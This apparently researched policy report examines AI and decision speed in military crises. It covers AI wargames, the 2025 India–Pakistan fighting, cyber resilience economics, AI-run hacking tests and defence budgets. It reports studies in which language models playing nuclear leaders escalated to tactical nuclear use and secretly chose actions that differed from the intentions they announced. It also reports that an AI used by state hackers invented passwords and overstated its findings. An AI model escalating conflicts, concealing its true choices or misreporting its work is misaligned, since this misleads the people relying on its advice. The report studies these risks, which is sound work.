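A low escalation score is a poor measure of safety because caution can invite attack. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared an American security council run by AI with one run by people. The AI council was more measured, while the human council acted more aggressively early on, for example by escorting ships through a Chinese blockade. China backed down against the human council but invaded Taiwan against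 the AI council. Each council faced only one crisis, so the difference may have been due to chance.

### Frontier models in a nuclear crisis

The models in the 2024 studies are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games over 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

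Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer and occurred in three games at most. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more severe one. Only that model was told the change was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, and both times an accident caused the last step. But the model had already chosen a large nuclear campaign in one case and a final nuclear warning in the other, and these deliberate choices had brought it close enough to all-out war for one accident to start it.

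GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight that had a deadline. The deadline limited the number of turns, and the model had as long as it needed for each move, so the result is not evidence about time pressure. The model escalated because it was about to lose for good. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

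These simulations all test judgement rather than speed, because the program waits for every player before it starts the next turn. The danger that a model will recommend a nuclear strike after an hour of computation is different from the danger that it will act before anyone can stop it.

### What do models playing models reveal?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models but little about the people who would lead a country in a nuclear crisis. Wargames exist to study human judgement, including what players fear and how they argue. Panda and Reddie also find it unsurprising that the models escalate, because much of the published writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in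 private, so models cannot learn from them.

Panda and Reddie say that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games. Given the rates for the individual models, this must be the share of games in which at least one side used them.

League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, offer another explanation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by AI models. The models avoided war in the first version, and again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times and let the models write their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's setup mattered. The simulations in RUSI's *AI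 Will Not Start Nuclear War* were also less extreme. Nuclear use was usually limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

The objection is right about human leaders, but the studies are still useful. League and Dawson reply that AI will at least advise the people who decide, so its tendencies are worth studying in their own right. The disagreement between the simulations suggests that a model's advice may depend more on the goal and options its user supplies than on any fixed tendency to escalate. The menu of options had a similar effect on people in Weiner's experiments.

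### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest recent test, because both countries have nuclear weapons and used large numbers of drones. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as militant camps, and Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. Drone attacks followed, and on 10 May the two sides fired missiles at each other's air bases. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

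India waited 15 days before it retaliated, compared with 11 days after an attack in 2016 and 12 days after one in 2019, so automation did not make the fighting start sooner. Once the fighting started, it spread further and faster than in those crises, but governments chose the main steps.

During the fighting, India's army used an automated network called Akashteer to connect its air-defence radars and guns, and an Indian general later said that AI had helped combine intelligence and identify targets. India reported that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night. Neither country has described a case in which its software responded to the other side's software with an attack that no one had ordered.

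Missiles left the least time to decide. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an Indian BrahMos cruise missile approaching the Nur Khan air base carried a nuclear warhead. That was far too little time to verify anything, but Pakistan could wait for the impact because one missile could not destroy its nuclear forces.

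Several things helped to contain the conflict. India announced that its first strikes had avoided Pakistani military sites, which gave Pakistan a reason to limit its response. Many of the later losses were drones, so there were no dead crews to avenge. After the United States and other governments urged restraint, the two armies' operations chiefs spoke by telephone on 10 May and agreed to stop fighting, though India denies that anyone mediated. All of this took hours or days. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's most senior officer, warned afterwards that in a future war the damage might come before outside powers could intervene.

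An accident three years earlier came closer to the start of a flash war. On 9 March 2022 India fired an unarmed BrahMos missile into Pakistan by mistake. Pakistan's air force tracked it for several minutes until it crashed near Mian Channu, killing no one. India took two days to admit the error and later dismissed three officers for breaking procedure. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. If Pakistan had had a rule to fire back automatically at the launcher, like the frigate's in the invented example, the mistake could have turned into a battle.

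### The wars with Iran

The 2026 Iran war is less informative about crisis speed because Washington chose when it would begin. There is no public evidence that automated systems on the two sides drove each other to escalate. Because Iran had no nuclear weapons, the war also cannot show how nuclear powers might contain such a process.

Fast, automated air defences probably helped to end an exchange between the United States and Iran in June 2025, because they left Washington with no deaths to avenge. After American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar. Air defences, which rely heavily on automation, shot down nearly all the missiles, and nobody died. Within hours, President Trump thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

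## Why does fast attack make resilience worth paying for?

Spending on limiting damage and recovering helps even when an attack is over before defenders can respond, while faster alarms and more analysts will not stop such an attack. This difference matters most in computer networks, where an attack has no flight time. Most of the evidence that AI can run such attacks comes from tests on undefended networks, but very fast attacks existed long before AI, so the case for resilience does not depend on AI.

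### Attack time and response time

Let *A* be the attack time, from an intruder's first foothold in a network to serious damage. Let *R* be the response time, from the same foothold until defenders contain the intruder. Defenders prevent the damage only if *R* is shorter than *A*.

Suppose defenders need 5 minutes to notice an intrusion, 60 to work out what it is and 120 to cut off the affected machines and accounts, which makes *R* 185 minutes. They can stop an intruder who needs a day, but not one who needs an hour. If AI made the analysis instant, *R* would fall to 125 minutes, which is still too slow to stop the faster intruder.

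Some attacks leave no time for a human response. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread by itself. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It also crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, which reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk could rebuild its central directory of users and machines only because a power cut in Ghana happened to keep one copy offline during the attack. A deliberate offline backup would have served the same purpose.

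### What a faster recovery is worth

The expected yearly loss from an outage is

*L* = *p* × *c* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance of an outage in a given year, *c* is its cost per day and *d* is the number of days it lasts. With a 20% chance of an outage that costs $10 million a day for 20 days, the expected loss is $40 million a year. Cutting recovery to five days reduces the expected loss to $10 million, so the faster recovery is worth up to $30 million a year.

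That sum assumes that defenders never stop an attack in time. The table shows what happens if they stop some of them.

| | Defenders stop 75% of attacks | Defenders stop 10% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with 20-day recovery | $10 million | $36 million |
| Expected loss with 5-day recovery | $2.5 million | $9 million |
| Yearly value of the faster recovery | $7.5 million | $27 million |

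If faster attacks cut the defenders' success rate from 75% to 10%, faster recovery becomes more than three times as valuable. If recovery takes 20 days, the response team's value falls from $30 million a year to $4 million.

The formula treats every day of an outage as equally harmful, but an enemy would time an outage to do the most harm. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Caracas briefly lost power as American forces entered during their operation in Venezuela. Restoring power a few hours later would have been of little use to the defenders. Armed forces therefore need some systems that keep working throughout an attack and others they can restore quickly.

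### Command networks and civilian systems

A command network with backup links, such as cable, satellite and radio, can keep working when one link fails. But if all three depend on the same software, one flaw could disable them together. Dispersed headquarters help if each has the staff and authority to take over from another, though every extra site gives an intruder another way in. A manual fallback, such as voice radio and paper maps, is slow but hard to hack. People have to practise it, which is partly why the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015.

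By keeping leaders in contact with their forces, these measures also support crisis stability.

Armed forces also rely on civilian power grids, ports and satellites. As Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The operator, Viasat, had to ship nearly 30,000 replacements. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Crews restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. Bahrami and colleagues conclude that Russia's cyberattacks early in the 2022 invasion were limited in scale and that Ukraine recovered quickly.

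Quick recovery is less useful if the attacker can soon strike again. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI could let attackers disrupt systems faster than their owners can repair them. Suppose each repair takes *d* days and the system then works for *g* days before the next successful attack. The system is down for *d*/(*d* + *g*) of the time. If repairs take five days and the system then works for 20, it is down 20% of the time. If it works for only one day before the next attack, downtime rises to 83%, and cutting the repair to one day would lower it to 50%.

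This is a forecast, and the wartime cases that Bahrami and colleagues review mostly had short-lived effects. Two of the paper's five contributors also work for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive AI.

### How fast are AI-run attacks?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete alone by how long a human expert would need to do them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models completed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend.

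AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and a second attack that no model had finished before in three of ten. These results show how much a model can do without help, but they don't measure *A*, because an attack that would take an expert days might take a model an hour or a week. According to AISI, the networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them.

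*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) timed an AI attacker on a simulated company network. Without defenders, the attacker seized 11 of 13 machines in four hours and 11 minutes. Against an AI defender, it seized six in 12 hours and nine minutes. At those speeds, a human team that could contain an intruder within an hour might still have prevented most of the damage.

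A smaller defending model noticed the attacker ten times faster than the larger one, but it did not replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the network. Because the defender never finished containing the attack, faster detection did not help, and the attacker again took 11 machines. Most of the researchers work for security companies, one of which developed the smaller model, and the timings come from a single scenario.

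AI attackers also make mistakes that defenders can exploit. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of leading models on realistic networks, found that the models set off decoys, left warning signs and often failed in the later stages of an attack.

The clearest evidence from a real operation is Anthropic's November 2025 report. It describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, often sending several requests a second, while people made a few key decisions. The AI sometimes invented passwords or overstated its findings, so the hackers had to check its work.

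### Did Mythos break into classified systems within hours?

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* places Warner's remark in the Intelligence Committee, of which he is vice-chair, while the Associated Press places it in the Banking Committee. The Senate Banking Committee's official page for a hearing that day, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses from think tanks, a research institute and a trade association. General Rudd was not among them, so Warner was relaying a second-hand account.

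In an Associated Press story published by SecurityWeek as *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an anonymous US official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The official said the model had found certain weaknesses within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

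Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* points out that this was an authorised test, not an outside attack. Finding a weakness is also different from breaking in, which matters for the model because *A* includes everything up to the damage. On the official's account, the test shows that AI can quickly find flaws even in well-protected systems, but it doesn't show how quickly an enemy could disable them.

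### Is machine speed new?

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks the idea of a new machine-speed threat is marketing. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026), he points out that the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988. In 2003, infections by another worm, SQL Slammer, doubled every 8.5 seconds. Language models are much slower than such programs.

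Hutchins accepts that intruders are getting faster. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes after gaining a first foothold to reach another machine or gain greater privileges. In 2025 the average was 29 minutes and the fastest case took 27 seconds. But breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Hutchins sees little evidence that AI explains the decline since then. Organisations often take days to remove an intruder after the first alert, so even criminals working by hand can move faster than organisations respond.

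The worms are an imperfect comparison because a worm only repeats the methods its author built in, whereas an intruder in a command network may have to find a new route when one fails. People have usually had to find those routes, but AISI's tests suggest that AI can now do much of this work. Hutchins argues that a simple script would be enough for most networks because they are so poorly arranged. That may be true of many companies, but a well-protected military network is harder to attack.

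One of Hutchins's arguments is already out of date. He uses an earlier AISI test, in which Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, to put the cost of each success at $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human hackers. The newer version succeeded in six of ten, which would cut that cost by about half. Hutchins's stronger point is that the model was attacking a network with no defences.

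### What both sides would buy

Governments that take the AI threat seriously recommend much the same defences as Hutchins. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI advised installing security updates, controlling access, configuring systems properly and keeping thorough logs, and Hutchins quotes this advice with approval. British ministers told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

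Hutchins would also give every machine its own administrator password and divide networks so that most machines cannot contact each other. In the loss formula, updates and access controls mainly lower *p*, while a divided network lowers *c* because an intruder can reach less of it. Tested backups lower *d*. These measures all work whether the attacker is a person, a worm or an AI model.

The disagreement is about adding AI that responds to attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning a national "Cyber Shield" of AI agents that would find weaknesses and contain intrusions, sometimes without waiting for a person. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, security specialists welcome the aim but warn that old equipment and slow patching would make the defence much slower than machine speed. Hutchins prefers simple rules that already exist in ordinary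 security software. When the software detects someone stealing passwords, for example, it can immediately disconnect the machine and lock the account.

### Why security centres stay open all night

A centre that keeps office hours is empty for about three-quarters of the week, and attackers can choose to strike at night or on weekends. An analyst on call at home who needs half an hour to wake up and log in is slower than the average intruder.

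Automatic defences can act during those hours, but someone still has to check whether the software was right and reconnect anything it cut off by mistake. That work can wait until morning for an office laptop, but not for a server that carries radar data. Such systems still need a night shift, though its job becomes supervising the software rather than stopping attacks directly.

It can also create more work. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports that AI tools searching government software for flaws produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. If intrusion alarms increase in the same way, a centre will need more staff or better filters, and tired analysts may miss a real attack.

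### When the defence causes the outage

Suppose software disconnects 1,000 machines a year, 990 of them wrongly, and each mistake costs $500 in lost work, for a total of $495,000 a year. If disconnecting the other ten prevents the outage in the earlier example, it saves an expected $40 million, so the software is worth using even though it is wrong 99% of the time. But if one mistake takes down the central network for five days, it costs $50 million, which is more than the software saves. This favours automatic disconnection for ordinary machines and human approval for the few systems on which everything else depends.

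Defensive measures have caused large outages even when nobody was attacking. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, and some organisations took days to recover.

On 17 November 2026, the NSA's internal classified network failed during what the agency called "routine maintenance" (ABC News, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026). The director of national intelligence linked the failure to work on PHP, a common programming language. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency staggered arrivals because logins put the most strain on the system. A source told Matishak that classified national security work continued.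 The network appeared to be working again by 20 November (DiMolfetta, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, 2026).

Maintenance caused the NSA outage, but automated defences that mistook normal activity for an attack could cause a similar failure in seconds. An enemy might also trigger such a failure by imitating an intrusion. Officers who lost a warning or command system during a crisis might not know at first whether their own software or an enemy had shut it down.

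## How much is being spent on resilience, and how much of it is due to AI?

NATO governments have promised up to 1.5% of GDP a year for resilience and related items by 2035, and the US government has asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for cyber activities, missile defence and survivable command systems. They mostly justify this by citing Russia, missiles and cheap drones. When officials cite AI or faster decisions, the money usually goes to planning and attacking faster. That is evidence that AI raises military spending, but not that it raises resilience spending.

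### Resilience, readiness and faster attack

Spending on resilience includes airborne command posts, backup power and offline copies of data. Spending on standing readiness covers night shifts, flying hours, training and maintenance. Spending on faster attack covers systems that help a force strike targets sooner or strike more of them.

Interceptors, which are missiles that shoot down other missiles, fit none of these well. They prevent damage, but they do not help anyone repair it or keep working despite it. Counting such active defences as resilience makes the total look much larger, so they are better listed separately.

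Official budgets don't separate these purposes because they sort money by who spends it and by type of cost. The main American accounts include procurement, research, and operation and maintenance. Many items also serve two purposes. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), for example, $3.1 billion would speed up work on a satellite network for "resilient, high-volume, low-latency communications". A network of many satellites is resilient because it can lose a few and keep working. Its short delays would also get target data to weapons sooner.

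Programme names are a poor guide too. Only $16.9 billion of the $53.6 billion requested for an item called Drone Dominance would buy drones. Another $14.4 billion would defend more than 250 sites against enemy drones, $13.5 billion would pay for logistics, and the rest would go to software, training and personnel. A separate request in June 2026, mainly to cover the war with Iran, included almost $12 billion for a single item that combined drones, target tracking from space, resilient satellite networks and advanced computing, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026).

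### NATO's 1.5%

At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's leaders agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% of GDP for traditional defence and 1.5% for "broader defence- and security-related" areas. The second category includes defending critical infrastructure and networks, strengthening civil resilience and expanding the defence industry, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). Spain negotiated an exemption from the target.

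The category therefore covers more than resilience. A government could meet its whole 1.5% by building ammunition factories, which would help it fight a long war but not keep hospitals running during a power cut.

At 1.5% of GDP, a $1 trillion economy would spend $15 billion a year. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, puts the 2026 defence budgets of the European allies and Canada at about $634 billion, or 2.53% of their combined GDP. That implies a combined GDP of about $25 trillion, so 1.5% would be roughly $376 billion a year.

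It is not known how much NATO countries already spend towards the target of 1.5% of GDP for defence-related projects. When their leaders met in Ankara in July 2026, NATO published figures for core defence but none for the 1.5%. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, said his country was already spending 1.5% on defence-related projects and 5.4% on core defence, though NATO's estimate for core defence was 5.1%. Four other members (Lithuania, Latvia, Poland and Greece) were also due to pass 3.5% for core defence in 2026, while ten would be only just above 2%. The allies will review the targets in 2029.

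### The American request for 2027

The US government requested $1.45 trillion for the Department of War in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. This is 44% more than in fiscal 2026. The table lists the main items, mostly from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026).

| Item | Request | Change from 2026 | Kind of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber activities | $20.5 billion | +36% | Resilience and attack |
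| Nuclear command aircraft and communication satellites | $5.9 billion | +46% | Resilience |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.9 billion | Not stated | Active defence |
| Counter-drone systems | $20.6 billion | +424% | Active defence |
| Core readiness and its support | $190 billion | +20% | Standing readiness |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | Not stated | Mostly faster attack |
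| Maven and the Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion | Not stated | Faster attack |

The rows cannot simply be added up, because the readiness item includes some cyber activities.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, initially put the cyber request at $11.3 billion, based on the first budget documents. That figure adds up the requests of Cyber Command, the armed services and defence-wide offices. The official total is nearly twice as high, presumably because it covers activities that the early documents had not itemised. MeriTalk later reported the higher figure and gave $15.1 billion for 2026. Both totals include attack as well as defence. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) promises better protection for weapons and computer systems, but also a cyber force "capable of delivering greater lethality". The share that goes to defence is not public.

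The overview gives the department's figure for the whole of Golden Dome, President Trump's plan to shield the United States from missiles, as $17.9 billion. The mandatory budget includes $17.5 billion for it, made up of $17.1 billion for the programme itself and about $0.4 billion for construction, including a radar site.

Two figures for drone spending are almost equal but cover different programmes. The $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance includes counter-drone defences. The $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems excludes those defences but includes other programmes, such as uncrewed ships and aircraft that the services were already buying.

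The nuclear command item is the clearest resilience spending in the request. It combines three programmes:

- $2.2 billion for the E-4C, an airborne command post;
- $2.0 billion for communication satellites that resist jamming and could work during a nuclear war;
- $1.7 billion for the E-130J, an aircraft that would relay orders to submarines, bombers and land-based missiles.

The department also wants $6.4 billion for missile-warning satellites, 71% more than in 2026. Most of the increase pays for resilience as well as warning, because it funds a network in lower orbits that is spread over many satellites to make it harder to disable.

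### What Congress had enacted by December

Congress had enacted almost none of this by early December 2026. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) reported on 24 November that none of the 12 annual spending bills had cleared Congress. A stopgap law funded the government until 11 December. Such a law generally holds spending at the previous year's level, and the Pentagon needs an exception to start new programmes or raise production rates under it.

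The programmes most closely linked to AI had the least certain funding. The administration had put $350 billion of its request into a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority. That bill included all of the money for Drone Dominance, nearly all of the money for Golden Dome and $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure. In July the House of Representatives passed a budget plan with only $60 billion for defence through reconciliation. President Trump was still asking for the full $350 billion on 12 November, according to *Trump Renews Push for Massive Defense Funding Boost* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026).

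The Senate Appropriations Committee drafted a smaller alternative. According to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, the bill moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget. It provides $9.4 billion for Golden Dome and $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems combined. It also provides $500 million for passive defences, which protect bases from drones without shooting them down. This $500 million is resilience spending in the strict sense, and amounts to about one dollar for every 94 the bill spends on additional munitions.

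In late November the White House asked Congress for a $5 billion exception to the stopgap funding measure so that work on Golden Dome could continue. It also sought money for submarines and authority to buy missiles and counter-drone systems (Rosenberg, 2026, *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*). On 8 December the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee introduced a bill that would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027 but left out the $5 billion (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*).

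### Europe, Britain and China

European governments publish total defence spending but few figures for resilience. The European Defence Agency counted €343 billion of defence spending by EU members in 2024 and expected €381 billion in 2025. In May 2025 the EU set up SAFE, a fund that can lend members €150 billion for joint arms purchases. Governments can use the loans for ammunition, air defence, cyber security, the protection of critical infrastructure, drones and AI, so readers can't tell from the fund's size how much is for resilience and how much is for attack.

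Britain's "Digital Targeting Web" has an unusually clear purpose, which is to connect sensors and weapons so that commanders can choose and strike targets faster. The government announced it in 2025 as part of more than £1 billion for digital systems.

China's official defence budget for 2025 was 1.78 trillion yuan, about $250 billion, and many outside estimates are higher. China does not publish how much of the budget goes to AI, cyber defence or hardened command posts. The official budget grew by 7.1% in 2022 and by 7.2% in each of the next three years, so its growth barely changed as AI advanced.

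### Does AI speed explain the money?

Officials might be expected to mention faster opponents if those were driving the spending. In the Hague declaration, NATO's leaders justified the 5% target by citing the long-term threat from Russia and the persistent threat of terrorism. They mentioned emerging technology once, as something for the allies to harness.

*Department of War*, a chapter of the White House's 2027 budget request, justifies Golden Dome as a defence against missiles, counter-drone systems as a response to the spread of inexpensive drones, and nuclear spending as necessary to maintain deterrence. AI has its own entry, which aims to keep America's lead and spread AI throughout the armed forces. None of the entries cites an opponent's faster AI as a reason to invest in surviving an attack.

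Past trends also suggest that the rise in spending is a response to Russia. CSIS reports that defence spending by the European allies and Canada rose by 33% in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54% between 2022 and 2025. That is about 3.6% a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and 15.5% a year afterwards. ChatGPT also appeared in 2022, so the timing alone doesn't show that Russia was the cause. But the countries that now spend the largest share of GDP on defence are mostly Russia's neighbours. The United States, which probably uses military AI more than any other NATO member, raised its spending by only about 8% in the same three years.

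An effect of AI seems most likely in cyber spending, since attackers have already used AI in real intrusions. The American cyber request grew by 36% to $20.5 billion, but it would have reached $21.7 billion if it had grown in line with the whole budget. Its share of the budget would therefore fall from 1.5% to 1.4%. This comparison is only a rough test of AI's effect, because the total is itself a political choice. President Trump announced in January that the military budget should be $1.5 trillion, three months before the department published its list of programmes.

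Some programme documents cite AI directly. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave Maven a permanent place in the budget. In a memo quoted by CSIS, he wrote that the Pentagon had to invest in AI "to maintain our data-driven decision advantage" and make AI-enabled decisions the cornerstone of its command network. A $500 million request for AI "Pace Setting Projects" also refers to the speed needed to stay ahead of adversaries.

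The next table grades the evidence that AI is driving the spending. The evidence is *direct* if officials give AI or faster decisions as the reason for the programme, and *partial* if AI is plausibly part of the threat or of what the money buys but officials mainly give other reasons. It is *absent* if the stated reasons and past trends suggest other causes, or if no breakdown of the spending is available.

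| Spending | Main stated reason | Evidence for AI speed as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's 1.5% | Russia and terrorism | Absent |
| Nuclear command systems | Surviving an attack; replacing old equipment | Absent |
| Golden Dome | Ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles | Absent |
| Core readiness | Heavier demands on the forces | Absent |
| China's defence budget | No breakdown by purpose | Absent |
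| American cyber activities | Advanced and persistent attackers | Partial |
| Counter-drone systems | Cheap and widespread drones | Partial |
| Autonomous systems | Lessons of recent wars | Partial |
| EU loans | Russia's war against Ukraine | Partial |
| Maven and the Joint Fires Network | Advantage from AI-enabled decisions | Direct |
| Britain's Digital Targeting Web | Faster targeting | Direct |

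Both of the programmes with direct evidence of a link to AI are meant to make attacks faster. The closest equivalent for resilience is Britain's proposed Cyber Shield of AI agents, which did not yet have a budget line.

AI may have influenced resilience spending in ways the public record does not show. The Pentagon keeps many details of Golden Dome and its AI programmes secret, and classified assessments may discuss opponents' AI at length. Politicians may also talk about Russia rather than AI because voters understand that threat more easily. But the public record gives no basis for attributing any particular share of the spending to AI.

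### Old spending under a new name

Some of the promised money for resilience may not be new. The Hague declaration states that allies "will account for up to 1.5%" of GDP, which allows them to count spending they had already planned. Suppose a country with an economy of $1 trillion already spends $12 billion a year on ports, railways and government networks that qualify. It needs only $3 billion more to reach 1.5%. If its officials count another $3 billion of existing projects, it meets the target without becoming any more resilient.

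In June 2025 the British government said it expected to reach 4.1% of GDP on NATO's new measure by 2027, when its defence budget was due to be 2.6%. The difference of 1.5% of GDP would meet NATO's target for resilience and related spending in full, eight years early. That much new spending would be hard to arrange in two years, so most of it was probably in existing budgets. Italian ministers went further and suggested counting a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily. After the American ambassador to NATO objected to creative accounting, the Italian government said it had no plans to count the bridge.

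Relabelling can also exaggerate the role of AI. Officials who want money for a database have good reason to call it an AI programme when AI is popular with their superiors. Part of the $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, for example, is probably for ordinary data-sharing software, so even the direct evidence in the table may overstate how much of the spending is due to AI.

### Is money for faster attack growing more quickly?

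Whether the American request favours attack over resilience depends on how the spending is classified. If all cyber spending counts as resilience, which is generous, cyber activities and nuclear command come to $26.4 billion. Autonomous systems and Maven, counted as attack, come to $56.3 billion, about twice as much. Adding Golden Dome and counter-drone systems to resilience raises it to $64.9 billion, more than attack. Adding the $46 billion for AI infrastructure to attack raises it to $102.3 billion and makes it the larger again, although the armed forces would also use those computers for intelligence, maintenance and office work.

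Growth rates are slightly more informative. The Pentagon's new request for autonomous systems is about four times the $13.4 billion it asked for a year earlier, while its requests for cyber activities and nuclear command grew by less than 50%. The request for counter-drone systems grew even faster, from $3.9 billion to $20.6 billion. The Pentagon is therefore planning large increases for attacking with drones and shooting them down, and much smaller ones for continuing to operate during an attack.

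Most of the increase for drones may never arrive, because $39.2 billion of the $54.0 billion for autonomous systems depends on the reconciliation bill. So does $14.4 billion of the counter-drone money. The Senate committee wants to pay for such programmes through the regular budget instead. It warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the success of Golden Dome, according to *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026).

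## What could give decision-makers more time?

Forces and a command network that would survive a first strike give a country's leader more time than any faster sensor could. The leader can wait to see whether a reported attack actually arrives before responding, rather than having to decide while the missiles are in flight.

### Forces that can wait

Missile submarines are the standard example. The US Navy has fourteen. If eight are at sea with 20 missiles each, 160 missiles would survive an attack that destroyed every American silo, airfield and port. In the alarm model, there are four alarms a year, and each takes two minutes on average to check. If leaders have five minutes to decide, one alarm every three years is still unresolved when they run out of time, compared with practically none if they have an hour.

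Submarines provide this time only if orders can still reach them. A president who expects to be dead or cut off within ten minutes has a reason to decide before then, so airborne command posts and jam-resistant satellites matter as much as the submarines. Britain's solution is for each prime minister to write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

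The Soviet Dead Hand system served a similar purpose. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND paper with information up to 2015, explains that it was meant to make generals confident enough of retaliation to accept it instead of pre-emption or launch on warning. But the officer in the bunker would have known very little. The sensors detect signs of an explosion such as light, ground shocks and air pressure, and about eight asteroids a year explode with the force of at least a kiloton of TNT. A terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow might set off the sensors and cut the communication links at the same moment.

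There is some evidence that secure forces let leaders wait. When India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022, Pakistan tracked it until it crashed and did not retaliate. It probably helped that one missile could not have destroyed Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also suggests that confidence in existing forces may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia, which considers itself weaker in conventional weapons, has explored uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. This comparison covers only two countries, which is too few to establish a pattern.

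Submarines can also reduce the other side's time to decide, because a missile fired from near its coast arrives sooner. Barrett suggests that the United States consider keeping its submarines in areas that Russian warning satellites cover. A navy has reason to object, because any limit on where its submarines patrol makes them easier to find.

### Does missile defence give time or take it away?

Defences against a few missiles can make it easier to wait. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. If it fires four at each incoming missile, it can engage 11. A president who sees a single missile coming from North Korea could try to shoot it down before considering retaliation, and a mistake would waste four interceptors instead of starting a nuclear war.

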